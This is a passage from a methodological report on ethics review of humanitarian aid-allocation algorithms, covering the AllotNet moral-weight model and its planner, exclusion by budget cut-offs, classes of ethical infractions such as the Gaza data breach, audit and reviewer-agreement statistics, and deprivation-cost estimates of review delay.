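People tend to help their own group, and a model trained on their choices will learn to do the same. Allot includes optional questions about religion, ethnicity and citizenship, and the model estimates how much a shared identity raises the chance that a participant helps someone. A setting called clean mode changes that estimate to zero. Suppose a participant's weights give a stranger a score of 2.0 and a less needy member of the participant's own group 1.8, plus 0.5 for shared identity. The full model predicts that the participant will help the group member, whose total is 2.3, but clean mode ranks the stranger first.

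Nowak argues that a model has to represent a bias before anyone can show that they have removed it. That is a good reason to measure favouritism. However, the model treats participants who skip the identity questions as if they shared no identity with anyone. Any favouritism in their answers could end up in the weights on the seven criteria, and clean mode would not remove it.

The setting also has no effect when AllotNet ranks real households, because their records contain no comparison with a participant's identity. The records do include displacement status and remoteness, which in some countries would partly reveal a family's ethnicity, so an agency would still have to check which households rank highest.

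### A population with known answers

The true weights behind real moral judgements are unknown, so a model trained on those judgements could be wrong without anyone noticing. Nowak therefore simulated people whose weights he had fixed beforehand. The simulation produced 5.6 million sessions and 104 million responses, and included eight moral types, regional differences, and favouritism concentrated in a minority. The model received the participants' choices and background details, but not their types.

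The system recovered the exact order of the seven criteria and traced the favouritism to one of its eight patterns. It also sorted participants into types with an adjusted Rand index of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It passed all sixteen checks set in advance, though Nowak acknowledges that two had looser pass conditions than their titles suggest.

The test was worth running because a model that failed it would be useless with real people. Passing it shows that the software can recover moral weights from a huge number of choices if people decide the way the model assumes. The simulated people came in eight types and decided by adding up weighted scores, which matches the model's structure. Real people may follow rules that no sum can express, such as never leaving out a household with a baby.

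The real study will also be far smaller, with several thousand comparisons in each group of participants. Nowak cites a guideline of at least 50 observations per weight in a neural network. The small correction in AllotNet has 2,353 weights, so it alone would need about 118,000 observations. He plans to compare AllotNet with an established statistical model that works better on small samples.

### From a household form to a payment

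To rank real households, AllotNet would use a written formula to convert intake form data, such as diet, shelter, disability and income, into a score from 0 to 1 on each of seven criteria. By default, two of the criteria have the same value for every household, so only five can affect the ranking. Nowak lets a programme's ethics review decide whether to activate the other two.

The planner then considers up to 81 aid packages for each household. They combine cash, vouchers or food with different durations, payment schedules and shares of the household's gap, which is the cost of its basic needs minus its income and other aid. The welfare gained from a package is

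*W* = (0.5 + 0.5*r*) × Σ *β*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ′),

where *a*ⱼ and *a*ⱼ′ are the household's scores on criterion *j* before and after aid, *β*ⱼ is the moral weight of that criterion, and *r* is a prediction of how well the gain will last. The planner divides *W* by the package's cost and funds the packages with the highest result until the money runs out.

The predictions come from a neural network trained on another simulation, whose rules Nowak set by hand from the literature on cash aid. The simulation assumes that, in a good market, cash for half the gap improves diet by about three-quarters as much as cash for the whole gap. This assumption favours giving smaller amounts to more households.

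### Who received aid in the demonstration

Nowak gave the planner $12 million to spend on 400,000 simulated households, of which 272,508 had a gap. The planner funded packages for 109,650 of those with a gap, or 40.2 per cent, at an average cost of about $109. Every package lasted three months, the shortest duration available. Nowak warns against reading this as advice about how long aid should last, because the result follows from the budget and the simulation's assumptions.

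Some evidence could favour the opposite approach. Stanford GSB (2013) describes an analysis of data on thousands of undernourished children in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Niger. The researchers estimated that "all-or-nothing" food aid, combined with a better measure of undernourishment, could reduce deaths and serious disabilities by 9 per cent. They cautioned that the data had limitations.

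Of the 1,000 simulated households with the best moral scores, only 384 received a package, and the top three received nothing. The other 616 were slightly needier than the households that received one, but meeting their basic needs cost a median of $163 a month, compared with $105 for those households.

| | Household A | Household B | Household C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral rank, of 400,000 | 4 | 281 | 221,544 |
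| Share of basic needs unmet | 82% | 97% | 6% |
| Monthly cost of basic needs | $78.50 | $271.97 | $106.13 |
| Monthly payment, for three months | $32.10 | None | $5.90 |
| Cost of the package | $125.01 | Not applicable | $40.12 |
| Welfare gained per $100 | 0.274 | Not applicable | 0.922 |

The moral ranking orders households by need, while the planner orders packages by the need they remove per dollar. A reviewer who saw only the moral ranking would expect A and B to receive aid long before C. But household C has almost no gap, so a tiny payment closes it. Under Nowak's cost rules, giving B the same kind of package as A, with cash for half its gap, would cost about $449, enough to fund 11 packages like C's.

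The reviewer would also miss that the family receives only $17.70 of the $40.12 spent on C. Administration costs $21, at $15 per household plus $2 for each payment.

The budget was large enough to help the 616 households. At their median need and costs, a half-gap cash package would cost roughly $255 per household, or about $160,000 in total, which is 1.3 per cent of the $12 million. That money would otherwise fund about 1,400 packages of average cost, a trade-off that a reviewer might well accept.

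Large families do badly because the criteria measure how severe a household's need is, not how many people share it. Closing the same relative gap counts equally for two people and for eight. Under Nowak's formula, basic needs cost about $68 a month for two adults and $164 for two adults with six children. If both households have the same relative gap and the planner counts households, aid to the couple provides 2.4 times as much benefit per dollar, before administration costs. If the planner counts people, aid to the family provides about 1.7 times as much, because it has four times as many members. Nowak says an agency that finds this pattern unacceptable would have to add an explicit fairness constraint. An ethics reviewer should ask for one before looking at any individual case.

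### When a place in the queue amounts to a refusal

In the demonstration, 162,858 households with a gap received no package because the money ran out before their turn, not because AllotNet rejected them. For a family, the result for that round is the same as a refusal, and it may be harder to challenge because nobody has made a decision to appeal against.

The rule still has some value. A household outside the budget stays on file, a person can move it up, and an official remains responsible for the final list. Togo's phone model, by contrast, set a cut-off that excluded more than half of the programme's intended recipients. But human review adds little if the software decides which households the reviewer will reach. At five minutes each, checking the 109,650 funded packages would take more than 9,000 hours, and the reviewers would still not see any household that the planner had left out.

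The latest version of AllotNet comes closer to rejecting households outright, because it lets an agency restrict the list to a fixed share of households with the highest moral scores. The planner then excludes the rest. Nowak tested this on survey data from real households, with a budget equal to a quarter of their total gap over three months. The table shows the share of food-insecure households that each method missed.

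| Survey | Planner alone | Planner limited to the top 15% | Cash to the worst diets first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kismayo, Somalia, 2016 | 23% | 62% | 43% |
| Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, 2019 | 64% | 53% | 38% |
| Colombia, 2020 | 78% | 78% | 76% |

The Somali figures are the most reliable, because the other two surveys had no data on how families coped with hunger and Nowak had to fill in that part of the measure. About 32 per cent of the Kismayo households were food-insecure, so a 15 per cent limit was bound to miss more than half of them. The limit also left 47 per cent of the budget unspent, so families went without aid solely because of a cut-off applied by the software. Nowak says the limit should depend on how common poverty is in the programme area. The limit also needs the same scrutiny as a rejection, since it has the same effect.

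An agency could make the rule against rejection more meaningful by giving reviewers a second list showing the neediest households that the planner left out and why each was left out. It could also reserve some money for these households. In the demonstration, a 2 per cent reserve would have covered the 616 households at the estimate above.

### Criteria withheld until 2030

Nowak plans to withhold the names and weights of the seven criteria until August 2030, because participants who knew how the study scored their answers might answer differently. Earlier research supports this concern, though he acknowledges that researchers usually embargo a study plan for a different reason, to keep others from publishing first. The secrecy may be incomplete, since participants who finish see how their own choices scored on the criteria.

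An ethics committee could still assess the household questions, the cost rules, the preference for small families and the results for each group. But it could not tell whether the criteria are compatible with impartiality, or whether two of them count the same hardship twice. It also could not decide whether to activate the two criteria that are off by default without knowing what they are.

Nowak could show the full specification in confidence to committee members who did not take part in the study. That would allow a proper review without influencing participants. But it would not meet the publicity condition for a fair process, because an agency still could not tell a family why it received its rank. Nowak wants people to be able to ask "why?" of any decision, and he points to AllotNet's readable weights as the answer. The public cannot read those weights until 2030, and even then the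 weights will explain only the moral ranking. The choice of package also depends on the neural network, which has 12,677 parameters and no comparable explanation.

Nowak does not plan to release the AllotNet software until the embargo ends. The embargo would matter less if nobody used the system before then. Nowak has applied for ethics approval to collect people's judgements for the Allot study, but the preprint records no decision. He says training a model for use in real aid programmes would need a separate ethics review.

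## How to measure ethical infractions

To find out whether an ethics review works, an agency has to count the ethical infractions the review is meant to prevent. But people also call an aid programme unethical because a prediction was wrong, because somebody suffered or because they object to its rules. If the count includes these complaints too, nobody can tell what a rise or fall in it means.

### Errors, harms, breaches and disagreements

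An infraction is a breach of an adopted standard. A prediction error is a gap between an algorithm's estimate and the truth, as when a family spends $90 a month but a formula estimates $150. A harm is a setback to someone's welfare, such as a month without enough food. A moral disagreement is a dispute about what the standard should be, for instance whether the most urgent cases should come first even when they cost more to help.

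Errors, harms and infractions can each occur without the others. A formula may overestimate the income of a family that still gets a place, in which case the error does no harm. In October 2026 WFP announced that half a million people in Gaza would lose food aid because of a funding shortage, and those people are harmed even if WFP applies every rule correctly. An official who looks up a neighbour's file out of curiosity commits an infraction even if the neighbour is never harmed.

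The standard has to exist before the decision, or critics could call any bad outcome an infraction afterwards. But this means an agency with a vague standard will record very few infractions. Reviewers should therefore keep a separate list of moral disagreements and use it when they revise the standard.

### A needy household that the formula missed

A proxy means test can deny aid to a widow who has no income but lives in a solid house she inherited, because it treats the house as a sign of wealth and places her just above the cut-off. This can happen even when staff enter the right answers and apply the right cut-off. Her exclusion is a prediction error and a harm, but whether it is also an infraction depends on how the agency wrote its standard.

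A standard that only requires staff to apply the approved formula to everyone is not much use, because exclusion errors are not infractions under it, however bad the formula is. If the standard instead promises every household aid according to need, every exclusion error is an infraction, including those in Togo, where the phone model wrongly excluded more than half of the poorest subscribers. This standard is not much use either, because every method of selection makes mistakes and would violate it.

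A workable standard would set a maximum exclusion error for the programme, meaning the share of eligible people it wrongly leaves out, and a deadline for staff to correct reported mistakes. A wrongful exclusion would become an infraction if staff missed that deadline. If an audit found that the programme had exceeded its maximum, that would also be an infraction, even if staff had handled every file properly.

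A woman whom the formula ranks correctly may still receive no aid because the money runs out before her turn. She is just as hungry as if the formula had ranked her too low, but there is no prediction error and probably no infraction.

### Aid taken at a checkpoint

Suppose soldiers stop a truck carrying 100 sacks of flour and keep ten. The algorithm chose the right families, so there is no prediction error, but some of them will get no flour. The soldiers did wrong, but the agency may not have. If the agency counts the loss as its own infraction, it will appear to behave worse in dangerous places. If it leaves the loss out, donors cannot see where the flour went. The simplest solution is to record the loss as diversion and note who was responsible.

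The agency may also have committed an infraction. Perhaps its standard forbids payments to armed groups, and the driver offered the ten sacks in return for passage. Some aid workers would defend him because the families might have lost all 100 sacks if he had refused. People may disagree about whether he acted morally, but the payment would still breach the standard. If reviewers keep finding such breaches justified, the agency should change the standard.

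WFP reported that looters had taken food from 15 of its trucks on their way to bakeries in southern Gaza, and it blamed the growing insecurity on hunger and anxiety about future supplies. Some of that food may have reached hungry people, though not through the bakeries. A measure of diversion should therefore count the food that didn't reach its intended recipients, without assuming that all of it was wasted.

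### The Gaza data breach

On 14 May 2026, intruders gained access to the application that people in Gaza use to register for WFP's food and cash. *UN food agency data breach exposes 600,000 Gaza households* (Bir, 2026) reports that the breach exposed names, identity numbers, mobile numbers and location data. WFP notified aid recipients through Telegram on 31 May, 17 days later. *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* (Antoniuk) reports that WFP suspended the application and that in early June it was still unclear whether anyone had leaked the data.

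The intrusion breached confidentiality as soon as outsiders gained access to the records, even though no algorithm made a wrong prediction. Names and neighbourhoods could help an armed group find people, but neither report describes a case of such harm. An agency that counted only proven harms would therefore not have recorded the breach.

An anonymous whistleblower told The New Humanitarian, a news outlet, that two days before the breach an independent expert had warned WFP's feedback service about weaknesses in the application. If that is true, a reviewer would ask who read the warning and whether they could have taken the application offline, which may have been possible in two days even if repairing it was not. WFP took 17 days to tell recipients, and whether that was an infraction depends on the deadline, if any, that its standard set.

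The breach could count as one infraction or as 600,000, one for each household. An agency should publish both numbers to show how often its security fails and how many households each failure affects. The 600,000 figure also needs checking, because WFP helps about 1.6 million people in Gaza each month, according to Antoniuk, which would be fewer than three people per household. The figure may include duplicate registrations or families that registered but did not receive aid.

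7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights organisation, argues that people in Gaza had to register to eat, so their consent was not meaningful and the World Food Programme owed them the highest degree of care with their data. An agency that accepted this argument could adopt stricter security rules for people who cannot realistically refuse. Until an agency does so, the argument about consent is a moral disagreement, whereas unauthorised access to the data would breach almost any privacy standard.

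### Five classes of infraction

*Ethical implications related to processing of personal data and artificial intelligence* (Kreutzer, Orbinski et al., 2025) reviewed 218 academic studies about handling the data of people in humanitarian crises and identified 22 ethical issues. Privacy appeared in 61 per cent of the studies, bias in 56 per cent and lack of informed consent in 42 per cent. Only 7 per cent mentioned people's inability to correct wrong information or get compensation. In the 66 studies that discussed AI, bias was the most common concern.

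These percentages measure what academics write about, not how often each problem occurs. Just over half of the studies cited a real instance of a problem. Ninety-four per cent had an author in a high-income country, and only seven studies had an author from a humanitarian organisation. The low figure for redress may reflect who wrote the studies more than how much redress matters in aid, since refugees in Lebanon lodged tens of thousands of appeals in two months of 2018.

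Twenty-two overlapping issues would be too many to count separately, so the five classes below cover those that bear most directly on allocation. The classes also include diversion, which is not among the 22, probably because Kreutzer and colleagues excluded studies of logistics tools.

| Class | Observable indicator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair exclusion | Households that meet the published criteria but remain without aid after the deadline for correction | All households that meet the criteria, registered or not |
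| Discrimination | A gap in exclusion error between groups that exceeds a margin set beforehand | Qualifying households in each group |
| Loss of privacy | People whose records someone saw or used without permission | All people whose records the agency holds |
| No reasons or appeal | Refusals without a specific reason, or appeals without an answer by the deadline | All refusals, or all appeals |
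| Diversion | Goods or money that left the agency and did not reach the intended recipients | Everything the agency sent out |

Infractions need a denominator because a programme that doubles in size will probably record more of them even if it is no worse. The denominator for unfair exclusion has to include people who never registered, or the measure would miss families without phones or papers. For discrimination, auditors need each group's exclusion error, because opposite errors can cancel out in a simpler measure, as they could in Togo's fairness audit.

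An agency could satisfy the fourth indicator with a form letter, so auditors should check whether the reason given would help a family spot a mistake. In an evaluation of cash aid to refugees in Lebanon, UNHCR and WFP (2023) concluded that the formula and appeals system favoured impartiality and efficiency over transparency and predictability. Refugees did not get clear reasons for their eligibility or ineligibility. A programme like this could have a good record on exclusion and a poor one on explanations, so the rates should stay separate.

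### What appeals can measure

Appeals seem the obvious source of data on unfair exclusion. In Lebanon, UNHCR used a formula to rank Syrian refugee families by predicted spending and gave those selected $175 a month. In 2018 it told families the result by text message and let those left out appeal. It received 67,500 grievances in September and October and admitted 2,740 families, according to its *Outcome Monitoring Report*. That is a success rate of about 4 per cent.

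The other 96 per cent of cases do not show that the formula was right, because a family whose poverty it had missed could not win an appeal, whatever evidence the family brought. UNHCR had reserved a limited portion of places for appeals, and they were open only to families that the formula already ranked as severely vulnerable and that matched one of several profiles the main selection tended to leave out. In effect, the appeals process was a second allocation rule for people the formula had ranked as poor but the programme had not reached. It did change who received aid. Older people headed 10 per cent of the families admitted this way, compared with 1 per cent of those selected by the formula alone.

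The later figures are no easier to interpret. WFP's *Joint Cash Assistance Operation for Basic Needs* reports that 13,500 families entered the programme through appeals in 2023, or 5 per cent of all those assisted. By then, the agencies had built some of the vulnerability profiles into the main selection, so families who would once have had to appeal could get aid without doing so. The two agencies' call centres answered 1.4 million calls that year, but most were not complaints. Of the calls to WFP, 17 per cent were claims about a programme and 32 per cent were requests for information. Families could lodge a claim only once a year, and the window for the cycle that began in late 2023 ran from 30 October to 11 December (WFP's *Targeting and Access to Assistance*). A family that lost its income in March would not appear in the appeal figures until the autumn.

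The agencies used a formula again for June to August 2026 but offered no appeals process. WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026) explains that the cycle was short and that the agencies had used all available funds to select as many families as possible from the start. This reasoning has some merit, because holding back places for appeals would have left other families waiting. But the number of successful appeals for that cycle will be zero however many mistakes the formula made. If the agencies' standard promised an appeal, every refusal would count as an infraction in the fourth class.

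Similar gaps appear in Jordan. The Jordan Times reported that more than 37,000 refugee families had submitted appeals to WFP during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an undated notice, *WFP's Assistance to Refugees in Jordan*, UNHCR told families that the appeal window had closed at the end of August and that WFP lacked the money to open another. By April 2026, WFP had ended food aid for all 135,000 Syrian refugees living outside the camps (WFP, 2026). Once a programme ends, its formula can no longer wrongly exclude anyone, so recorded exclusions would fall to zero just as hardship increased. Agencies therefore have to report harm as well as infractions.

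Coverage figures have a proper denominator, the number of households deemed vulnerable, but they exclude poor households that the assessment wrongly classed as better off. UNHCR reports that 84 per cent of the displaced Syrian households deemed vulnerable in Lebanon in 2025 received assistance, so aid did not reach 16 per cent of the households the agencies recognised as poor.

### When better detection looks like worse conduct

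The number of recorded infractions depends on how many occur and on how many somebody notices:

recorded infractions = true infractions × detection rate.

Better detection can make a programme's conduct appear to worsen when it has improved, a distortion called detection bias. Suppose a programme commits 100 infractions in a year and detects 20 per cent of them, so it records 20. It then opens a hotline, trains its staff and introduces an ethics review. The next year it commits 60 infractions and detects 50 per cent, so it records 30. Infractions have fallen by 40 per cent, but recorded infractions have risen by 50 per cent. Detection bias is especially likely when an agency introduces a review, because reviewers look for infractions as well as preventing them.

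Detection can also vary between groups in the same programme. In UNHCR's survey in Lebanon, almost 70 per cent of families admitted through appeals knew how to report a problem with their bank card or PIN, compared with a usual figure of over 90 per cent among other recipients. If both groups had problems at the same rate and everyone who knew how to report one did so, the families admitted through appeals would report about a fifth fewer problems per family. An agency that relied on complaints might then send staff to the wrong group.

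### Random audits

A random audit avoids most of this bias because the auditors, not the victims, decide which cases to examine. Suppose auditors draw 400 decisions at random and find infractions in 12, or 3 per cent. A different 400 would have given a slightly different result, so they should also report a range. A common formula for the 95 per cent interval, known as Wilson's, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

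where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of decisions and *z* is 1.96. With *p* at 0.03 and *n* at 400, the interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent. In a programme that makes 20,000 decisions, that means between 340 and 1,040 infractions, with a best estimate of 600.

The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the size of the sample, not the size of the programme. In Lebanon, for example, UNHCR and WFP found that some households falsely claimed to be headed by a woman so that they would get more aid. The programme was too large for staff to visit every home, but 400 visits would have been enough for a rough estimate of how many households did this.

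The audit sample has to include people whom the algorithm left out, because an audit of recipients alone can uncover diversion and inclusion errors but not unfair exclusions. The sample also has to be random. Auditors who choose sites where they suspect infractions will find more per visit, which helps to stop them, but the results can't be used to reliably estimate the total number.

When infractions are rare, even a few false alarms by auditors can distort the result. If auditors wrongly flag 1 per cent of sound decisions, about 4 of the 12 cases they found would be false alarms. A second auditor should re-examine every flagged case and a sample of the others.

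### Combining an audit with complaints

An agency can estimate how many infractions nobody noticed by comparing two sources. Suppose an audit finds 40 infractions and complaints reveal 30, with 10 in common. The agency knows of 60 different infractions. Complaints revealed 10 of the audit's 40, or a quarter. If they also revealed a quarter of all infractions, the total must be

40 × 30 / 10 = 120,

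which means that 60 remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

The result holds only if the two sources are independent, meaning that an infraction found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Auditors who read the complaints before choosing which villages to visit will find many of the same cases, and an overlap of 20 would give an estimate of only 60. If complaints come mostly from towns with good phone coverage while auditors concentrate on remote villages, the two sources will share few cases, and an overlap of 5 would give an estimate of 240.

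Independence between the two sources is much more plausible if the audit sample is drawn at random and the auditors do not see the complaints until they finish. The overlap then gives the missing detection rate, with complaints detecting about 25 per cent of infractions. But with only 40 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 40 per cent, which puts the total between roughly 75 and 210. Some infractions will also escape both sources. The estimate of 120 leaves out, for example, a family that is on no list and does not know it may complain.

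### Whether reviewers agree

A count of infractions means little if two reviewers would classify the same case differently. For example, two reviewers could read the same 200 cases separately and each flag 20, or 10 per cent, but not the same 20.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 5 | 15 |
| First reviewer does not flag | 15 | 165 |

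They agree on 170 of the 200 cases, or 85 per cent, which sounds reassuring. But most cases are unproblematic, so the reviewers would often agree even if they flagged cases at random. Both would flag a case 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for an agreement of 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this level:

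*κ* = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The reviewers' kappa of 0.17 suggests that they barely share a definition of an infraction.

The infraction rate is 2.5 per cent if the agency counts only the cases that both reviewers flag, and 17.5 per cent if one flag is enough. An agency could cut its reported rate by a factor of seven by requiring two flags instead of one, so it should choose the rule before anyone reads the files.

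Kappa tends to be low when infractions are rare, even if reviewers are fairly consistent, so it is better to publish the whole table. Here the table shows that the reviewers agreed on only 5 of the 35 cases that at least one of them flagged. The agency should ask them to explain the other 30. The cause will often be a vague standard, such as a rule that reasons must be "adequate", which the agency can replace with a list of what a refusal letter must contain. If the reviewers understand the standard the same way but disagree about whether it is right, more training will not help.

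Agreement also does not make reviewers right. Two people who rely on the same false summary will agree that nothing is wrong.

### The case for a single score

Counting every infraction equally puts a late letter on a par with a month of hunger. A severity-weighted score avoids this by multiplying the rate in each class by a weight and adding up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₅*r*₅,

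where *r*₁ to *r*₅ are the five rates and *w*₁ to *w*₅ their weights. Supporters argue that managers need such a score to decide where to spend a limited budget for improvements. Managers who refuse to set weights still set priorities when they spend the money, but nobody can see or challenge their reasoning.

The weights given to different infractions can decide which district scores worse. Suppose two districts have the same numbers of qualifying households and refusals. District A has 4 unfair exclusions and 60 unexplained refusals, and district B has 10 unfair exclusions and 12 unexplained refusals. If an unfair exclusion counts *k* times as much as an unexplained refusal, A scores 4*k* + 60 and B scores 10*k* + 12. A is worse if *k* is below 8, and B is worse if *k* is above 8. Readers could not see this dependence on *k* in a report that gave only the final scores.

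One objection is that some wrongs have no common measure. It is hard to say how many privacy losses equal one act of ethnic discrimination, and a sum allows enough small wrongs to outweigh a grave one. Supporters of a single score can reply that a manager with money to fix only one problem has to compare them anyway. That is true of spending decisions, but it does not justify a public record in which prompt letters make up for discrimination, because impartiality forbids discrimination outright. An agency could set a separate limit for each class of wrong and use the score only to choose among problems within those limits.

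Critics also point out that the agency would choose the weights and could give low ones to whatever it does badly. Outsiders, including people who depend on the aid, could set the weights before anyone sees the results. The agency could also publish the range of weights over which its conclusion holds. If B is worse for every *k* above 8 and nobody involved would accept a *k* below 20, the exact figure doesn't change the conclusion. The ethical matrix used for forecasting models avoids weights by keeping concerns in separate cells.

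The incentive to hide cases is harder to deal with. If a manager's job depends on the score, every recorded infraction threatens that job, and a heavy weight gives staff a reason to reclassify a serious case as a minor one. A plain count also gives staff a reason to hide cases, but weighting makes the problem worse because relabeling a case can improve the score as much as better conduct does. The best protection is to calculate the score only from random audits by outsiders, never from staff reports. The agency could also treat deliberately concealing a case as an infraction.

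On balance, the five rates should be the public record. A weighted score helps an agency decide internally what to fix first, provided the weights appear next to it.

### What would show that review reduces infractions

Agencies can easily count overrides, meaning recommendations that reviewers changed or rejected, but the count shows only that reviewers were active. Suppose reviewers override 60 of 1,000 recommendations, and an audit finds that 16 of the overrides removed an infraction, 4 created one and 40 made no difference. If the original list contained 30 infractions, the final list would contain 18.

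To find out whether ethics review reduces infractions, an agency has to save the algorithm's original recommendations and have auditors check a random sample of both the original and reviewed lists without knowing which is which. This costs little and doesn't delay aid, but it measures only the effect of reviewers' changes to individual decisions. Developers may take more care when they know their work will be reviewed, and the comparison misses this effect because it is already present in the original list. It also leaves out people who suffered during the review.

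A randomised trial could measure the whole effect of ethics review. An agency would randomly assign some districts to review and others to its usual procedure. Both groups would use the same algorithm, standard and budget per household. The same auditors would then sample decisions from both groups without knowing which districts had a review, so that they would be equally likely to detect an infraction in either group. They would also record harm from delay. If the agency planned to introduce review everywhere, it could draw lots for the order in which districts started.

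Such a trial would need about 3,800 decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the infraction rate from 3 to 2 per cent. Decisions within a district also tend to be similar because the same staff make them, so each additional decision adds less information. If auditors took 50 decisions per district and the correlation within districts was 0.02, they would need roughly twice as many decisions, or about 150 districts in each group. Few aid programmes are that large. Several agencies could pool their results if they used the same standard, or one agency could test for a larger effect.

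A research ethics committee would have to approve the trial and might object to leaving some districts without a review. Its decision would depend on whether the agency had enough reviewers for every district and whether there was already good evidence that review helps.

None of the evaluations of the six cases above includes such a trial. Itad's comparison of COVAX's regular rounds with its other allocations comes closest, but leftover doses could explain the difference, and some of the regular rounds had no review either. The study of the American child-welfare hotline showed that staff can resist a faulty score, but not that their decisions breached fewer standards than the software's would have. Kreutzer and colleagues, after reviewing 218 studies, still say that auditing methods urgently need to be developed. Until an agency has its own audit results, it can only assume how many infractions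 a review will prevent, so it should test how much its decision depends on that assumption.

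## When review is worth the delay

A review that catches mistakes can still do more harm than good if people go hungry while it is under way. Of the 52 articles on research in humanitarian crises that Bruno and Haar examined, 21 discussed the ethics review process, more than any other theme. They describe a conflict between people's vulnerability, which makes review important, and the urgency of an emergency, which makes ordinary review impractical. To decide whether a review is justified, an agency has to estimate both the harm of waiting and the harm the review would prevent.

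### What a day of waiting costs

Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, define deprivation cost as the economic value of the suffering caused by lacking a good or service. They argue that relief planners should minimise the sum of this cost and the cost of delivering aid.

Every delivery supplies some people and leaves others waiting. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016), in *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, count the extra suffering of those left waiting as a cost of the delivery plan. They criticise models that count only missing supplies, because a village that has gone two days without water may need it more urgently than a larger one that ran out this morning. Late supplies also cannot make up for missed ones, since someone who has gone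 three days without food cannot eat three days' rations when the truck arrives.

Disasters destroy the markets that normally set prices for water or food, so researchers ask people what they would pay. *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions* (Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues, 2016) did this for drinking water and found that the cost of going without it does not rise in proportion to the wait. *Evaluating economic impacts of water deprivation in humanitarian relief distribution* (Macea, Amaya and colleagues) instead asked people to choose between ways of buying water after different periods without it, and found that timely delivery was worth considerably more than the normal market price.

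One function for water comes from Moreno, Alem and colleagues (2018), in *An effective two-stage stochastic multi-trip location-transportation model with social concerns*. Diehlmann, Hiemsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Include Social Costs in Humanitarian Objective Functions*, converted it to euros. After cancelling a common factor, the cost for a person who has waited *t* hours is

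*γ*(*t*) = 31,752 × (e^(0.1172*t*) − 1) / (e^(0.1172 × 72) − 1).

This comes to about €108 after one day, €1,900 after two and €31,752 after three. The third day alone costs 277 times as much as the first. A one-day review therefore does far less harm if it begins when the taps fail than if it begins two days later.

The amounts themselves are unreliable. *The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs* (van Steenbergen, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2023) uses a function for relief supplies that rises more slowly than the water function, with a deprivation cost of e^(0.065*t*) − 1 for each hour. Added up over time, it makes three days about 46 times as bad as one day, compared with 295 times under the water function. Diehlmann and colleagues cite a review in which functions for the same good differed by a factor of three or more. In their own example, a plane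 carrying water for two cities has to land in one of them first, and tripling the deprivation cost changes which city the planner should choose.

Surveys of what people would pay can also undervalue the suffering of poor families, who may offer less for water they need just as badly. Some researchers instead rate suffering from 0 to 10. For an ethics reviewer, how suffering changes with the length of the wait is probably more useful than the price, because it implies that a long wait for a few people can be worse than a short wait for many.

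### Lives lost to slow ethics review

Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a legal scholar, applied similar reasoning to medicine in *A Method to Estimate the Cost in Lives of Ethics Board Review of Biomedical Research* (2011). In outline, their method multiplies the number of lives a treatment saves each year by the length of time ethics review delayed the study that proved the treatment works. If a treatment saves 4,000 lives a year and review delayed the study by three months, the estimate is 1,000 deaths.

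The estimate assumes that patients got the treatment later by the full length of the delay. This would not be true if the researchers were also waiting for money or drugs, since the study could not have started sooner. The estimate also assumes that doctors would have adopted the treatment three months earlier if the results had appeared that much sooner, although medical practice often changes slowly.

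Defenders of ethics committees can also object to the choice of studies. A calculation based on a successful treatment leaves out the many studies whose treatments turn out useless or harmful, where delay causes few deaths or even prevents some. If only one study in ten leads to a treatment that saves lives, the average number of deaths from delay per study is a tenth of the number for the successful study. The calculation also omits the harm that review prevents, such as injuries in studies that a committee stopped or changed.

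Even so, the method draws attention to people whom committees can easily overlook. Committees can identify a patient injured in an approved study, but not the patients who would have lived if the study had finished sooner. In aid work, the people waiting are often already on a list, and no trial is needed to show that food relieves hunger. This removes one of the method's weak assumptions, but the calculation must still account for the benefits of review.

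### Both sides of the calculation

Review is worth the delay when the harm averted by corrections, minus the harm done by mistaken overrides, exceeds the cost of waiting.

Suppose 10 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations for 10,000 households are wrong. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly change 2 per cent of the good ones. Each change determines whether a household receives a month of aid, so 30 household-days are at stake in each change. A household-day is one day that one household spends without the aid it needs.

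The agency could make everyone wait for the review, or it could release most of the aid at once and hold back only the fifth of cases that its software flags as doubtful. In this example, that fifth contains 70 per cent of the errors.

| | Everyone waits | Only flagged cases wait |
|---|---|---|
| Households waiting | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong recommendations among them | 1,000 | 700 |
| Errors corrected | 600 | 420 |
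| Good recommendations spoiled | 180 | 26 |
| Net gain, in household-days | 12,600 | 11,820 |
| Cost of each day's wait, in household-days | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Longest wait that is worthwhile | 1.26 days | 5.9 days |

Flagging gives up only 6 per cent of the gain but allows reviewers more than four times as long. In general, the longest worthwhile wait is

*d* = *h* × [*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*],

where *h* is the number of days at stake per change, *e* is the error rate among the cases that wait, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of good recommendations they spoil. The number of households cancels out, so a large programme can afford no longer a wait than a small one.

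The acceptable delay depends heavily on how long the aid lasts. If each change determined a year of aid instead of a month, everyone could wait up to 15 days. In the monthly example, the vaccine stockpiles' target of two working days would be too slow for reviewing the whole list but fast enough for the flagged cases. The 15 working days that WHO's ethics committee averaged during the Ebola epidemic would be too slow for both.

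### How the simplifications affect the answer

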